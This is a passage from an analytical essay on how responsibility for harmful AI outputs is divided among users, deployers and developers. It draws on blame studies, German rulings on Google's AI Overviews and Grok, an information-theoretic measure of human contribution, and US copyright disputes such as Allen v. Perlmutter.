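| Percentage of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | System |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three, first round | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One participant, second round | 10 | 55 | 35 | Excluded |
| Another, second round | 12 | 47 | 41 | Excluded |
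| The third, second round | 25 | 30 | 45 | Excluded |

The first of these moved the system's whole share to the deployer. The second scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. If the system's share was $a$, each remaining share $s$ became $100s/(100-a)$, so the deployer's 40 became about 47. The third reduced the deployer's share and more than doubled the victim's.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system (73%), some of its fault moved to the victim or the user. In many of those, the remaining shares simply rose in proportion, but in 27% of cases the victim or the user took on more than a proportional share. Blaming the machine can therefore harm victims, because a victim's own share of fault usually reduces the compensation. Some participants drew the opposite lesson. One explained: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

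The same experiment offers some support for the idea that responsibility follows contribution, duty and control. Participants said whether each party had caused the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When one party met more of these conditions than another, it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. But parties that met exactly the same conditions received similar shares only 37% of the time, so the division also depended heavily on something else. Participants decided alone, without the discussion a real jury would have. Every case was also an accident, and deliberate abuse of a photograph might produce a different pattern.

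How human the system seems may affect these judgments. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies in which people who saw an AI system as having a mind blamed it more. Joo warned that companies could use this tendency to make AI systems scapegoats. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found at most a weak link between blaming the system and seeing everyday AI systems as having minds.

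On Character.AI, people design chatbot characters for others to talk to. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied 2,078 Reddit posts and a sample of the characters, and found no clear consensus among users on whether the platform, the person who designed a character or the person talking to it is responsible for unwanted output.

### What 272 experts thought

Experts were much readier to name a responsible party. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts rated how responsible different parties are for addressing each of 24 risks, including toxic content, false information and fraud, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

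For nearly all the risks, the experts gave a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users as moderately responsible at most, although they considered users among the most vulnerable. One expert compared the situation to social media, where individuals are responsible for sharing misinformation but platforms "should bear the brunt" of the concern.

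Not all the experts put developers first. One thought governments and regulators had even more responsibility than private companies, because protecting the public is ultimately their job. The panel also agreed less about who was moderately responsible than about who was primarily responsible, and many disputes about shared responsibility concern the middle of the scale.

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked who should *address* a type of risk, so their ratings do not establish who is to blame in the photograph case. A developer can be the party best able to reduce the number of abusive pictures in general while the user is most to blame for a particular one. Similarly, when the user had ordered the hacking, Carro and Lagnado's participants thought the developer was better placed than the user to foresee the harm,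 but blamed the user more.

### The rules developers write for their models

Developers use some of the same distinctions when they tell their models how to behave. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to hold its unrequested actions to a higher standard than those a user or deployer has requested. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments without being told to is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. By this standard, the invented crime in the accusation case is a particularly serious failure, because nobody requested it.

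The constitution also treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that happens through someone else's free choice. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a student who later breaks into a house. Claude is also supposed to consider how much its help adds to what is freely available, which is close to what Lepora and Goodin call centrality.

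The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have a more explicit rule about who supplied the material. A model may translate, summarise or otherwise transform sensitive text from the user, even where it should not write such text from scratch, as long as it doesn't add further restricted material. It must not produce or transform sexual content involving minors, even if the user supplied it. The user's stated intent also matters under the Spec, so a model can give directions to the nearest bank, but not to someone who says they want to rob it.

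The letter case fits the rule about transformation fairly well, since the system only tidies the user's own words. The photograph case doesn't, because the system adds the sexual content, even though the user supplied the photograph. It is harder to say whether the harm in that case is direct, because the system makes the picture but the user shows it to others afterwards, and the wrong could lie in either act.

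These documents guide a model's conduct and do not settle who is liable. Applying their reasoning to the company is also risky. A user's request may be a good reason to judge the model's output less severely, but the company decided in advance, without instruction from any user, which requests its model would carry out.

### Whether shared responsibility binds anyone

If everyone is partly responsible, each party can blame another. The user says the product should have refused, the deployer says it only rented the model, and the developer says the user had bad intentions. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that audiences are receptive to this, since they blamed the user less once a developer appeared. *Owning what one did not make*, a paper on creative work with AI, predicts that users themselves will feel less answerable for an output if they feel they had little influence over it. The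 paper presents this as a hypothesis to test, and adds that a weak sense of ownership doesn't excuse a publisher from checking the output.

Lepora and Goodin give a good reply in their précis, where they write that each co-principal bears full responsibility for the outcome, shared with the others, so blame is not a fixed sum to be divided. If four members of a firing squad hit the victim's heart at the same moment, none of them can claim to be responsible for only a quarter of the killing, or to have made no difference because the other three shots would have been enough.

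The same is true of lesser contributors. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, a contributor's blame depends on the wrong and on that person's own part in it, not on anyone else's blame. In their example, Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing but acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame. The deployer in the photograph case is therefore no less to blame for ignoring a month of complaints if the user turns out to be thoroughly malicious. The deployer's blame would be reduced only if that discovery changed the facts about the deployer, for example by showing that the user had defeated safeguards nobody could have expected to fail.

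Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total, so a person who loses $100,000 should not collect that amount from each of three defendants. Some American courts handle this through joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the full amount from any one defendant who is at fault, even slightly. Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for deployers and users who are careless with generative AI, partly because users often can't pay. The rule would not help victims whom jurors blame instead of the system, because their compensation is reduced before it is divided among the defendants.

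The reply also doesn't help when nobody can identify who is responsible. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of a database of AI incidents, found that both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4% of them, and that 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes. In one, pictures of girls from the Spanish town of Almendralejo, altered to make them appear naked, circulated before anyone had identified the company behind the app, so the victims could not pursue it, however much blame it deserved.

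If blame has no fixed total, it also has no guaranteed minimum, which is awkward for this view. In the accusation case, the user who asked about the teacher may bear no blame. The deployer may have been slightly careless in its checks and the developer slightly careless in its training, and neither becomes more blameworthy because the other parties were nearly innocent. The teacher could lose their career even though nobody is more than slightly to blame.

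## How generators compare with drawing software and search engines

Companies facing claims over generated content often compare the product with an older one that people rarely sue over. Grok's defenders compared it to a pen. Google compared its AI-written summaries to its search engine when two German publishers sued over a summary that associated them with scams. A regional court in Munich rejected Google's comparison in LG München I (2026). The choice of comparison matters because the law is fairly settled on who is responsible for a drawing or a list of links.

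The older products also differ a good deal from each other, as the table shows.

| Technology | The user supplies | The system supplies | What the maker can see and stop | Who has answered for the content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pen | Every mark | Ink | Nothing after the sale | The user |
| Drawing software | The subject and most of the choices | Tools, filters and corrections | Little of what users draw, but it can build in checks | The user |
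| Search links and snippets | Search terms | A selection of other people's pages, in order, with extracts | Searches and results; it can remove a link | The page's author; in Germany also the search company, after notice of an obvious violation |
| Autocomplete | The first word or two | The rest of the search | Its suggestions; it can block one | In Germany, the search company after notice |
| Answer summaries | A question | New text based on web pages | The answer and the pages behind it; it can show no summary | German courts disagree |
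| Free generation | A request, sometimes with a photograph or draft | Most of the words or the picture | Requests and outputs on its own servers; it can refuse | The company, in a Hamburg case about Grok; mostly undecided elsewhere |

### What Photoshop refuses to open

Drawing software, unlike a pen, can block some uses. In early 2004, users of Photoshop CS, then the latest version of Adobe's image editor, found that it would not open scans of certain banknotes. Adobe had built in a detector supplied by a group of central banks that works against counterfeiting. When the detector recognises features of a note's design, the program shows a warning instead of the picture.

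A toolmaker can decide in advance that its tool won't handle a certain kind of picture. Nobody concluded that Adobe had therefore authored all the pictures Photoshop does open. This counts against O'Driscoll and McGreal's argument that the BBC became a principal of a whole lecture by cutting one remark, and it should reassure a deployer that worries about becoming answerable for everything its filters let through.

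Banknotes are easy to detect, though, because a central bank prints the same design millions of times and wants machines to recognise it. A photograph of a person doesn't show whether that person agreed to a sexualised version. A deployer can't detect consent from the image, but it can refuse all such edits of real people, including the few that the subject wanted. Adobe accepted a similar drawback, since Photoshop also blocks people who want to scan a banknote for an innocent reason.

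Photoshop has also become harder to classify. In 2010 Adobe added Content-Aware Fill, which covers an unwanted object with material adapted from the rest of the picture. In 2023 it added Generative Fill, which lets a user select an area and type what should appear there. Adobe's servers generate the new part, so the company receives the request and the image, which it doesn't need when somebody uses the brush. A user can now draw one half of a picture and generate the other half in the same program, so we need to know which feature produced the harmful part to say who is responsible for the result.

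### Links, snippets and suggested searches

A page of search results raises the same problem, because it mixes other people's text with the search company's own. Links and snippets, the short extracts under the links, are the simplest part because the company chooses and orders them but somebody else wrote the words. American courts have generally held that Section 230 protects search companies from claims over snippets.

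German courts reach a similar result through the concept of a *Störer*, or interferer. People can ask for an order to stop a violation of their rights. A direct interferer causes the violation by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer deliberately contributes to it, for example by making use of what another person does. Neither has to be at fault, because the order only requires them to stop, so claimants don't have to prove what somebody at the company knew, which is so difficult in American libel cases. An indirect interferer, however, is liable only if it has neglected a duty to check.

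The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, applied this to autocomplete in 2013. A businessman had complained that Google suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" as additions to his name. The court reasoned that Google does more than pass information along, because its program processes users' searches and forms combinations of words, which Google offers as its own suggestions. Google is therefore responsible for them in principle. But the court saw the wrong mainly as a failure to prevent harm, and it limited Google's duty to what was possible and reasonable. Google normally had to act only once it knew of the violation.

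In 2018 the same court was more lenient about ordinary search results. According to LG München I's summary, the court thought the internet would be practically unusable without search engines, and that requiring them to check every page would threaten their existence. A search company also has no relationship with the people who write those pages, so it usually can't find out whether a claim is true. It therefore has to act only after it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

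Both rulings assume that the company handles text that other people wrote or typed. Even the suggestion "fraud" reflected what earlier users had searched for.

### The two publishers and the AI Overview

The first plaintiff in the Munich case is a publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop. The second belongs to it and publishes books and magazines, mostly on technology and history. They said that a search on 20 January 2026 for the shop's name and the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") had returned a damaging AI Overview, a summary that Google's generator produces and displays above the links.

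This one began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and changing names to avoid being traced, then advised readers what to do. A search six days later produced a different text, which added a claim about unexpected bills for "premium gold packages" after telephone calls.

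The generator had apparently confused the publishers with other businesses. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam" after the shop's name, so the user didn't need to think of it.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter, including by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still gave much the same answer. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

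On 28 May the court issued an interim injunction forbidding Google to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held that the overviews were Google's own content and that Google was a direct interferer, for three reasons.

The court relied partly on the form of the text. A list of search results shows links and extracts, but Google's overviews answered the question in new wording, under headings that none of the linked pages used. The court attributed the overviews to Google because Google had introduced the generator and only Google could influence its algorithms.

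The court gave more weight to the second reason, that the overviews made claims found in none of the sources. No linked page connected the publishers with the dubious businesses or claimed that they kept switching between those names. The law firm's warning may have been accurate about the business it described, but Google's system falsely applied it to somebody else.

The third reason was that the publishers would otherwise have had no adequate remedy. They could not sue the websites, which had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could ignore any falsehood that took investigation to expose. The court treated this problem, which a philosopher might call a responsibility gap, as a reason not to extend the search-engine rules to overviews.

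### Google's arguments and the court's answers

Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, since its search engine only displays other people's information automatically. It said that no violation was obvious from the publishers' notices, because it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other businesses. The court replied that Google could have compared the overview with the pages it was based on, without contacting anybody. It also noted that people can use the internet without AI Overviews, so the 2018 court's main reason for leniency did not apply. Google suggested at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

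Google also argued that sensible users see the links, understand that the summary comes from other websites, and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered with a rule from press law. Newspapers are liable for a front-page statement that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The overview was also complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to check all the links.

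In Georgia, by contrast, warnings helped OpenAI defeat Walters's claim, partly because Riehl had not believed the output. The Munich court asked how an ordinary reader would understand the text. That seems the better approach for a feature that appears above search results whether or not the user wanted an AI answer.

Google also pointed to customer complaints on review sites that the publishers had failed to deliver paid subscriptions, and to some forum posts that mentioned changes of name. The court was not persuaded, because German law requires whoever makes a damaging factual claim to prove it, and a few reviews by unknown customers are weak evidence. None of the reviews described people who had subscribed without realising it.

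The court classified the statement about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects even if it is unreasonable. It still prohibited the statement because the opinion rested on a false connection. It also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. Google is therefore liable for the text as its own statement, even though it does not receive full free speech protection for it.

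Google said that the texts had disappeared after it updated its system. After the update, similar searches produced overviews with a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious business. The court thought the old claims could come back, because Google had not formally promised to prevent them or face a penalty.

### What the publishers lost, and the appeal

The publishers failed on two points, and each publisher has to pay 10% of the court costs. One point concerned a claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. That claim is not very damaging, so the publishers had to disprove it themselves, but their sworn statement did not mention it.

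The other was a claim that the publishers sold subscriptions by dubious means and collected debts. The court found this claim in neither overview and said that readers could at most have inferred it. That is puzzling, because the first overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends with a warning about a known scheme that does those things. Perhaps the court read the warning as describing the scheme and not the publishers.

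The court also left open whether Google has to check an overview only after someone complains, because the publishers had complained twice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comment, suggests that the duty to investigate complaints could matter more to search companies than whose content an overview is. That seems likely, because a duty to investigate any plausible complaint, not only obvious violations, would change how these companies work even if a higher court decided that the words were not Google's.

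Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Google told The Decoder that the decision was not yet final and that overviews are designed to reflect information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). By 12 June it had said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). No appeal ruling seems to have followed by early December. Under German procedure, appeals in interim cases end at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice could settle the matter only in a full lawsuit.

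### Three other German decisions

The Frankfurt Regional Court considered a Google AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery in September 2025. According to the overview, surgeons sever the hidden part of the penis and move it outwards. In fact they cut only the ligaments that hold it in place. A group of doctors argued under competition law that Google was abusing its dominant position by putting off their patients.

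They lost, mainly because the court read the whole overview, and the next few lines explained that surgeons loosen the ligaments, so a reader would end up with the right idea. The court did accept that a false overview could be an unlawful obstruction of a business. Reports differ on whether it regarded the text as Google's own. According to heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the judges left that open. The trade site PPC Land reports that they doubted Google's claim to have no influence over the output, and thought it could not simply disown a summary that its own techniques had produced. heise also reports that Google has cut the share of medical and financial searches that get an overview, sometimes to below 1%. If so, Google has a good deal of control over when an overview appears, though not over each sentence in it.

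Two weeks later, LG Hamburg (2025) ordered xAI to stop spreading a claim that Grok had made about Campact, a campaigning association. Grok's public account had replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, which denies receiving any. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that Campact found out because anyone on X could read the exchange. The Hamburg court held that xAI had at least adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on the account, and that users would take them seriously because Grok describes its answers as based on facts.

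The order is only a few paragraphs long, and xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true, so it is a weak precedent. The idea of adoption also fits the case poorly. A company adopts a statement when it takes responsibility for what someone else said, but the order identifies no one else who had said this about Campact. The Munich court's description of the output as the company's own statement is simpler.

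The strongest support for Google's view comes from a Berlin decision four days after the Munich one. A perfume seller objected that Google's AI Overviews and its AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation, named the seller's brands when users asked for cheap imitations. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the claim. The judges thought a reasonably attentive user sees AI answers as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. They also found that Google does not steer what the answers contain, which depends on what other people have published and how well it fits the question.

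These two decisions conflict less than they seem to. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the brand in its own commercial communication, and an answer that lists imitators of a perfume does not advertise Google's own products or services. The perfume seller also did not claim that the system had invented the imitations, which real websites offered, so the seller had someone else to sue.

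But the courts do disagree on the facts about Google's product. The Berlin court says Google has no decisive influence over the content, while the Munich court says only Google can influence the algorithms. Both are partly right, because nobody at Google picks the words of a particular answer, but Google designs and adjusts the system that does. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, partly because search engines have always processed information automatically, and partly because liability for every answer could make companies too restrictive. But the Berlin description does not fit the publishers' case, because an answer cannot depend only on what other people have published if it contains a claim that none of them made.

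### New wording, complete answers and new facts

The German cases suggest that a generated answer differs from a list of links in three ways. The system uses new words, readers may take the answer as complete, and the answer may contain something that no source does. These differences don't always occur together, and in the three example cases they suggest that different people are responsible.

New wording is too broad a test of responsibility, though it is the easiest difference to see. In the letter case, the system may rewrite half the sentences, but the accusation of theft is still the user's. Similarly, turning a photograph into black and white changes every part of it, but nobody would hold the software company responsible for what the photograph shows. The test does make the system responsible for the false accusation against the teacher, but only because it makes the system responsible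 for everything it generates.

It did have some effect in Munich. For claims that might have come from customer reviews, such as the failure to unlock paid content, the court held that Google had made them its own by putting them in words the reviewers had not used. This is the least convincing part of the judgment. If a summary accurately reports that several customers complain about a shop, the customers have made the claim, and rewording it adds little. A better reason would have been that the overview presented the complaints as established facts. A sentence beginning "some customers say" would also have been in Google's own words, but it would have attributed the complaints to customers.

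The harm depends more on whether readers take the answer as complete. A parent who asks about the new teacher and gets a confident paragraph may never open a link. In Frankfurt, the same consideration helped Google, because a reader of the complete answer would have found the correction in it. But how far people will rely on a statement doesn't show who made it. A newspaper is still the author of a snippet from its article, even if the snippet is all that anyone reads.

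It gives no useful result in the other two cases. The neighbour's employer does take the letter as a complete accusation, but the accusation comes from the user who sent the letter. In the photograph case, the picture answers no question and may deceive nobody, but it still violates the person in it.

The remaining factor, whether the system adds new facts, seems to matter most. In the letter case, it adds none. If it added that the police had confirmed the theft, the company would bear some responsibility. In the accusation case, the system supplies every damaging detail.

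But a claim that appears in no source can still be true. The Decoder cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi in which Google's overviews, using the Gemini 3 model, were correct 91% of the time. For 56% of the correct answers, the linked pages did not support the overview. A company that deleted every unsupported sentence would lose many true ones. If the sources don't support a statement, that is a reason to attribute it to the company and to check it, but it is defamatory only if it is also false and damaging.

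The photograph case needs a broader version of the test, because a picture that everyone knows is fake makes no factual claim. The broader test is whether the system added the part that makes the output harmful. It did, but the user asked for that addition, whereas the parent in the accusation case did not ask for any mention of a crime. The test gives a reason to involve the company in both cases, but it takes the blame off the user only in the accusation case.

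The test is easier to apply to a chatbot that answers without searching the web. There are no linked sources to which a claim could be attributed, so any fact that the user did not supply came from the system. But acting on the test is harder, because the Munich court could tell Google to compare the overview with its sources, and this kind of chatbot has none. Its deployer would have to look for a source after the chatbot generates an accusation, or withhold it.

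The Munich court's argument about remedies works best where the harmful part is new to everyone, as in the teacher's case. The parent did nothing wrong and no website made the claim, so the teacher can sue only the company. The neighbour accused of theft can sue the user who wrote the letter, and the person in the photograph can sue the user in that case, provided the users can be identified.

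## Whether the model's share of the content can be measured

It is easy to tell whether the system added the harmful part of an output when the user supplied all or none of it. Many requests fall in between, and a measure of the model's share of the content would then be useful. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for text, based on comparing how predictable an output is with and without the user's request.

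### Counting surprise in bits

Xie and colleagues start with the probability that a language model gives to an output $y$, and define the output's self-information as:

$$I(y) = -\log p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model would produce $y$ without any request. With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit. A text with a probability of one half carries one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another, so less probable texts carry more information.

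The same calculation with the user's input $x$ gives the conditional self-information:

$$I(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

This is the surprise that remains once the model has the request. The human contribution, $\varphi$, is the proportion of the original surprise that the request removes:

$$\varphi = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}$$

The model's share is the rest, $1 - \varphi$.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the corrected letter accusing the neighbour carries 400 bits on its own. The model can predict most of it from the user's draft, which leaves 60 bits. Then $\varphi = 340/400$, or 85%. Suppose the false answer about the teacher also carries 400 bits, but the parent's question reduces this only to 340. Then $\varphi = 60/400$, or 15%. So far the measure matches what most people would say about the two cases.

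### How well the measure works

Nobody knows the human share of a text, so Xie and colleagues built a collection of texts whose order by human share is hard to dispute. They took 2,000 items from each of four domains: academic paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts, and poems. For each item they gathered a summary, a title and, except for the poems, a subject of a few words, using GPT-3.5 to write any that were missing. Language models then either polished the full text or wrote a new one from one of the shorter versions.

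The scores fell as the input shrank. When Llama-3 produced news articles, the average score was 85% for polishing, 56% for writing from a summary and 31% for writing from a subject. Writing from a summary scored much higher for academic abstracts, at 85%, probably because their summaries were about half as long as the abstracts, while news summaries were only about a seventh as long as the articles.

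$\varphi$ counts everything that the request makes more predictable, which is why a subject of about four words can account for a surprisingly high 31% of a 500-word article. If the subject is a certain war, for example, the names of its generals become more predictable, so they count toward the user's share even though the model learned them in training.

Xie and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgments. Three annotators looked at 1,500 pairs of requests and outputs and chose the one in each pair with the greater human contribution. All three gave the same answer for 91.47% of the pairs. Where the majority disagreed with the measure, the two scores were mostly close. However, the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left out the pairs with the closest scores. They also told the annotators to judge how much of the output's total information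 came from the human. The comparison is some evidence that the formula captures this ratio, but the researchers did not ask the annotators who wrote the text or who should be held responsible for it.

Other properties of the measure would be awkward in a dispute about blame. For the same request, a longer output gets a lower human score, so users could reduce their share of a libel by asking for a longer one. The score also falls when the deployer raises the temperature, a setting that makes token choice more random, so a user's share can change even though the user has done nothing differently.

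The measured share also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. ChatGPT doesn't provide the probabilities it used, so Xie and colleagues scored its outputs with other models. The ranking, from polishing down to subject, stayed the same. That is reassuring for research, but in a lawsuit the two sides could hire experts who use different models and get different percentages for the same libel.

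### Scoring only the harmful clause

A user can supply all of the harmful content in a few words while the model adds pages of harmless detail. Suppose a user asks for a long, cheerful newsletter item about a colleague's retirement and tells the system to include the false claim that she stole from the staff fund. The system adds details about the cake, the speeches and the weather. The user's share of the item could easily be as low as the parent's share of the answer about the teacher, even though this user asked for the lie and the parent only asked a question.

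Xie and colleagues score whole texts, but their formula also works for part of one. Because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its surprise is a sum, and each clause contributes its own amount. For a harmful clause $h$ that follows some earlier text $c$, the human share is

$$\varphi_h = \frac{I(h \mid c) - I(h \mid c, x)}{I(h \mid c)}$$

The table applies this to four outputs. All the figures are invented.

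| Output | Whole text: bits without and with the request | Human share | Harmful clause: bits without and with the request | Human share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter, corrected only | 400, 60 | 85% | 40, 2 | 95% |
| Letter, with an added claim that the police confirmed the theft | 440, 96 | 78% | 40, 36 (added claim) | 10% |
| Newsletter item with the lie the user ordered | 400, 340 | 15% | 40, 2 | 95% |
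| False answer about the teacher | 400, 340 | 15% | 40, 36 | 10% |

The last two outputs have the same overall score, but their scores for the harmful clause differ widely and correctly indicate who was responsible for it. The second letter has the opposite problem. The user supplied most of the text but hardly any of the claim about the police, so the overall score would hide the system's contribution.

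Scoring the clause is clearly better, but someone must first make a legal or moral judgment about which clause is harmful, because the formula treats a bit of information about the cake the same as a bit about the theft. Creativity researchers have a similar difficulty. They often use information theory to measure surprise, but, as Ismayilzada and colleagues explain, the usual definition of creativity also requires value, because otherwise random nonsense would qualify.

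Even the score for the right clause can mislead. Suppose the parent asks whether the teacher has ever been convicted of anything. That question makes a sentence about a conviction much more predictable, so the surprise of the false clause might fall from 40 bits to 20. The parent's share of the libel would then be 50%, even though the parent accused nobody, because the formula measures only how much more predictable the question made the clause.

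The model's share is even harder to measure in the photograph case. Xie and colleagues tested only text, and they say that a change of medium between the request and the output raises more complex problems. Most of the information in a picture is fine detail, such as the texture of skin or the folds of a curtain. A few words from the user would account for very little of that information, even if they specified exactly what makes the picture harmful. A picture also can't be scored clause by clause.

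Often nobody outside the company has the request at all. For such cases Xie and colleagues estimate the least that a human must have contributed:

$$\hat{\varphi} = \frac{I(y) + N \log \tau}{I(y)}$$

$N$ is the number of tokens, and $\tau$ is the lowest average probability per token at which the model could still plausibly have produced the text. Any surprise beyond what $\tau$ allows must have come from a person. This measure is useful for spotting text that a model could not have produced from a short request. It is much less useful for libel, because a lie in ordinary language may get a low score even if a person typed every word.

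### Why the Copyright Office says prompts are not enough

The law divides a work between a person and a machine according to who controlled the result. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) applies this approach to prompts, the instructions a user gives the system. It concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over an output to make them its authors.

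The Copyright Office's argument starts from the rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. A prompt tells the system what the user wants, but the system determines how the output expresses it. The Office relies on earlier cases about people who gave others detailed directions. One court held that someone who hires another person to carry out their idea is the author only if the hired person's work is "rote or mechanical transcription".

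To show the gap between a prompt and the resulting picture, staff at the Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. They also specified the weather, the lighting and a highly detailed wooden setting. The picture showed the cat and the pipe but not the wood. The system filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression, and gave it a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the staff ran the same prompt again, they got a very different picture.

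The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag had urged the Office to be more generous, arguing that a person should count as an output's author if their instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect their original conception. The Office accepts that future systems might give users that much control. It also distinguishes prompts from material that users made themselves, such as a drawing that remains visible in the output. Its approach therefore suits the letter case well, since the user's own sentences remain after the corrections.

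The Office bases its judgment on the degree of human control, not on how predictable the result is. Jackson Pollock could not foresee exactly where his paint would land, but he chose the colours and layers and moved the paint himself. In contrast, $\varphi$ measures only predictability. A short request for a famous poem makes the output highly predictable but gives the user no control over the poem's words.

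### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen, an artist in Colorado, is challenging the Office's position in court. In 2022 he used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the state fair. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time, and he eventually chose one, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it.

The Office was willing to register his own changes if he gave up any claim to the underlying Midjourney image. He refused, and sued in September 2024. In August 2025 he argued that his use of a generator was like other people's use of cameras, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*.

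In the US Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers instead compare Allen to a collector who commissions a painting and rejects several attempts before accepting one. They answer the camera argument with an 1884 Supreme Court case about a portrait photographer, who was an author because he had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and light. They also point out that nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one, and that he could only accept or reject each image as a whole.

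That argument may not last. The lawyers say in a footnote that the case does not concern newer models, released since early 2025, which let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. Someone who uses such a model to move a lamp or change a facial expression has more control than Allen had.

The case was still pending on 28 May 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?*, 2026), and there seems to have been no ruling by early December. Even a win for the Office might settle less than people hope, because its lawyers say the judge should overturn its refusal only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a separate dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet cartoon character whose creator used only seven prompts. On the Office's reasoning,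 the difference between seven prompts and 624 does not matter, because copyright does not reward effort.

### Song lyrics on request

The Copyright Office had to decide whether a user could claim an output, but the German court in *GEMA v. OpenAI* had to decide who was legally responsible for one. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had largely reproduced in response to simple requests for them.

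OpenAI argued that the users who made those requests were responsible for the outputs. The regional court in Munich rejected this argument on 11 November 2025. It held that the users' simple requests had not determined the content, and that OpenAI was responsible because it had selected the training data, trained the models and was answerable for their design and for what they had memorised. The court also held that the memorised lyrics inside the models were themselves copies, but it rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters. The ruling was open to appeal.

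The information measure would give almost the opposite answer. A model that has memorised a song's lyrics can predict most of them once the first line has appeared, so they carry little information. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the whole song carries 60 bits without a request, and that a request naming the song reduces this to 6. Then $\varphi$ is 90%, so the formula attributes nine-tenths of the song to the person who typed its title. If a court relied on this number, a company would look less responsible the more thoroughly its model had memorised the song.

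The calculation divides the text between the user and the model and leaves out the songwriter, who wrote the lyrics. The court avoided this problem by asking how the lyrics got into the model and who had put them there.

### Whether a test for credit can serve for blame

The Munich court had good reason to ask who determined the words, because the wrong was copying them. In many other cases, the wrong lies in what copyright lawyers call the idea. The user in the photograph case supplies a theme and somebody else's face, which falls far short of authorship by the Office's standard. But the theme and the face make the picture a violation, so the user can be fully to blame without being its author.

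Libel is similar, because the damage usually comes from a factual claim that could be worded in many ways. Copyright protects neither facts nor ideas, so a person who tells a system to write that a colleague stole money has contributed almost nothing that copyright would cover. This fits the finding that people can deserve blame for a text without deserving credit for it.

Choosing among outputs also matters more for blame than for copyright. Allen entered at least 624 prompts, each of which returned four images, so he chose from about 2,500. Picking one of 2,500 images conveys only about 11 bits of information ($\log_2 2500 \approx 11.3$), far less than a picture contains. The Copyright Office gives no credit for selecting a single output. But if a user generates dozens of sexual images of a real person and posts the most humiliating one, that choice makes the offence worse, even though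 it conveys few bits.

A lack of control has different consequences in copyright and negligence. If nobody controlled the expression in a picture, nobody gets the copyright, and the public can use it freely. A company accused of negligence can't rely on a lack of control so easily, because the claimant will ask why it released a product when its staff couldn't control what the product would generate about real people.

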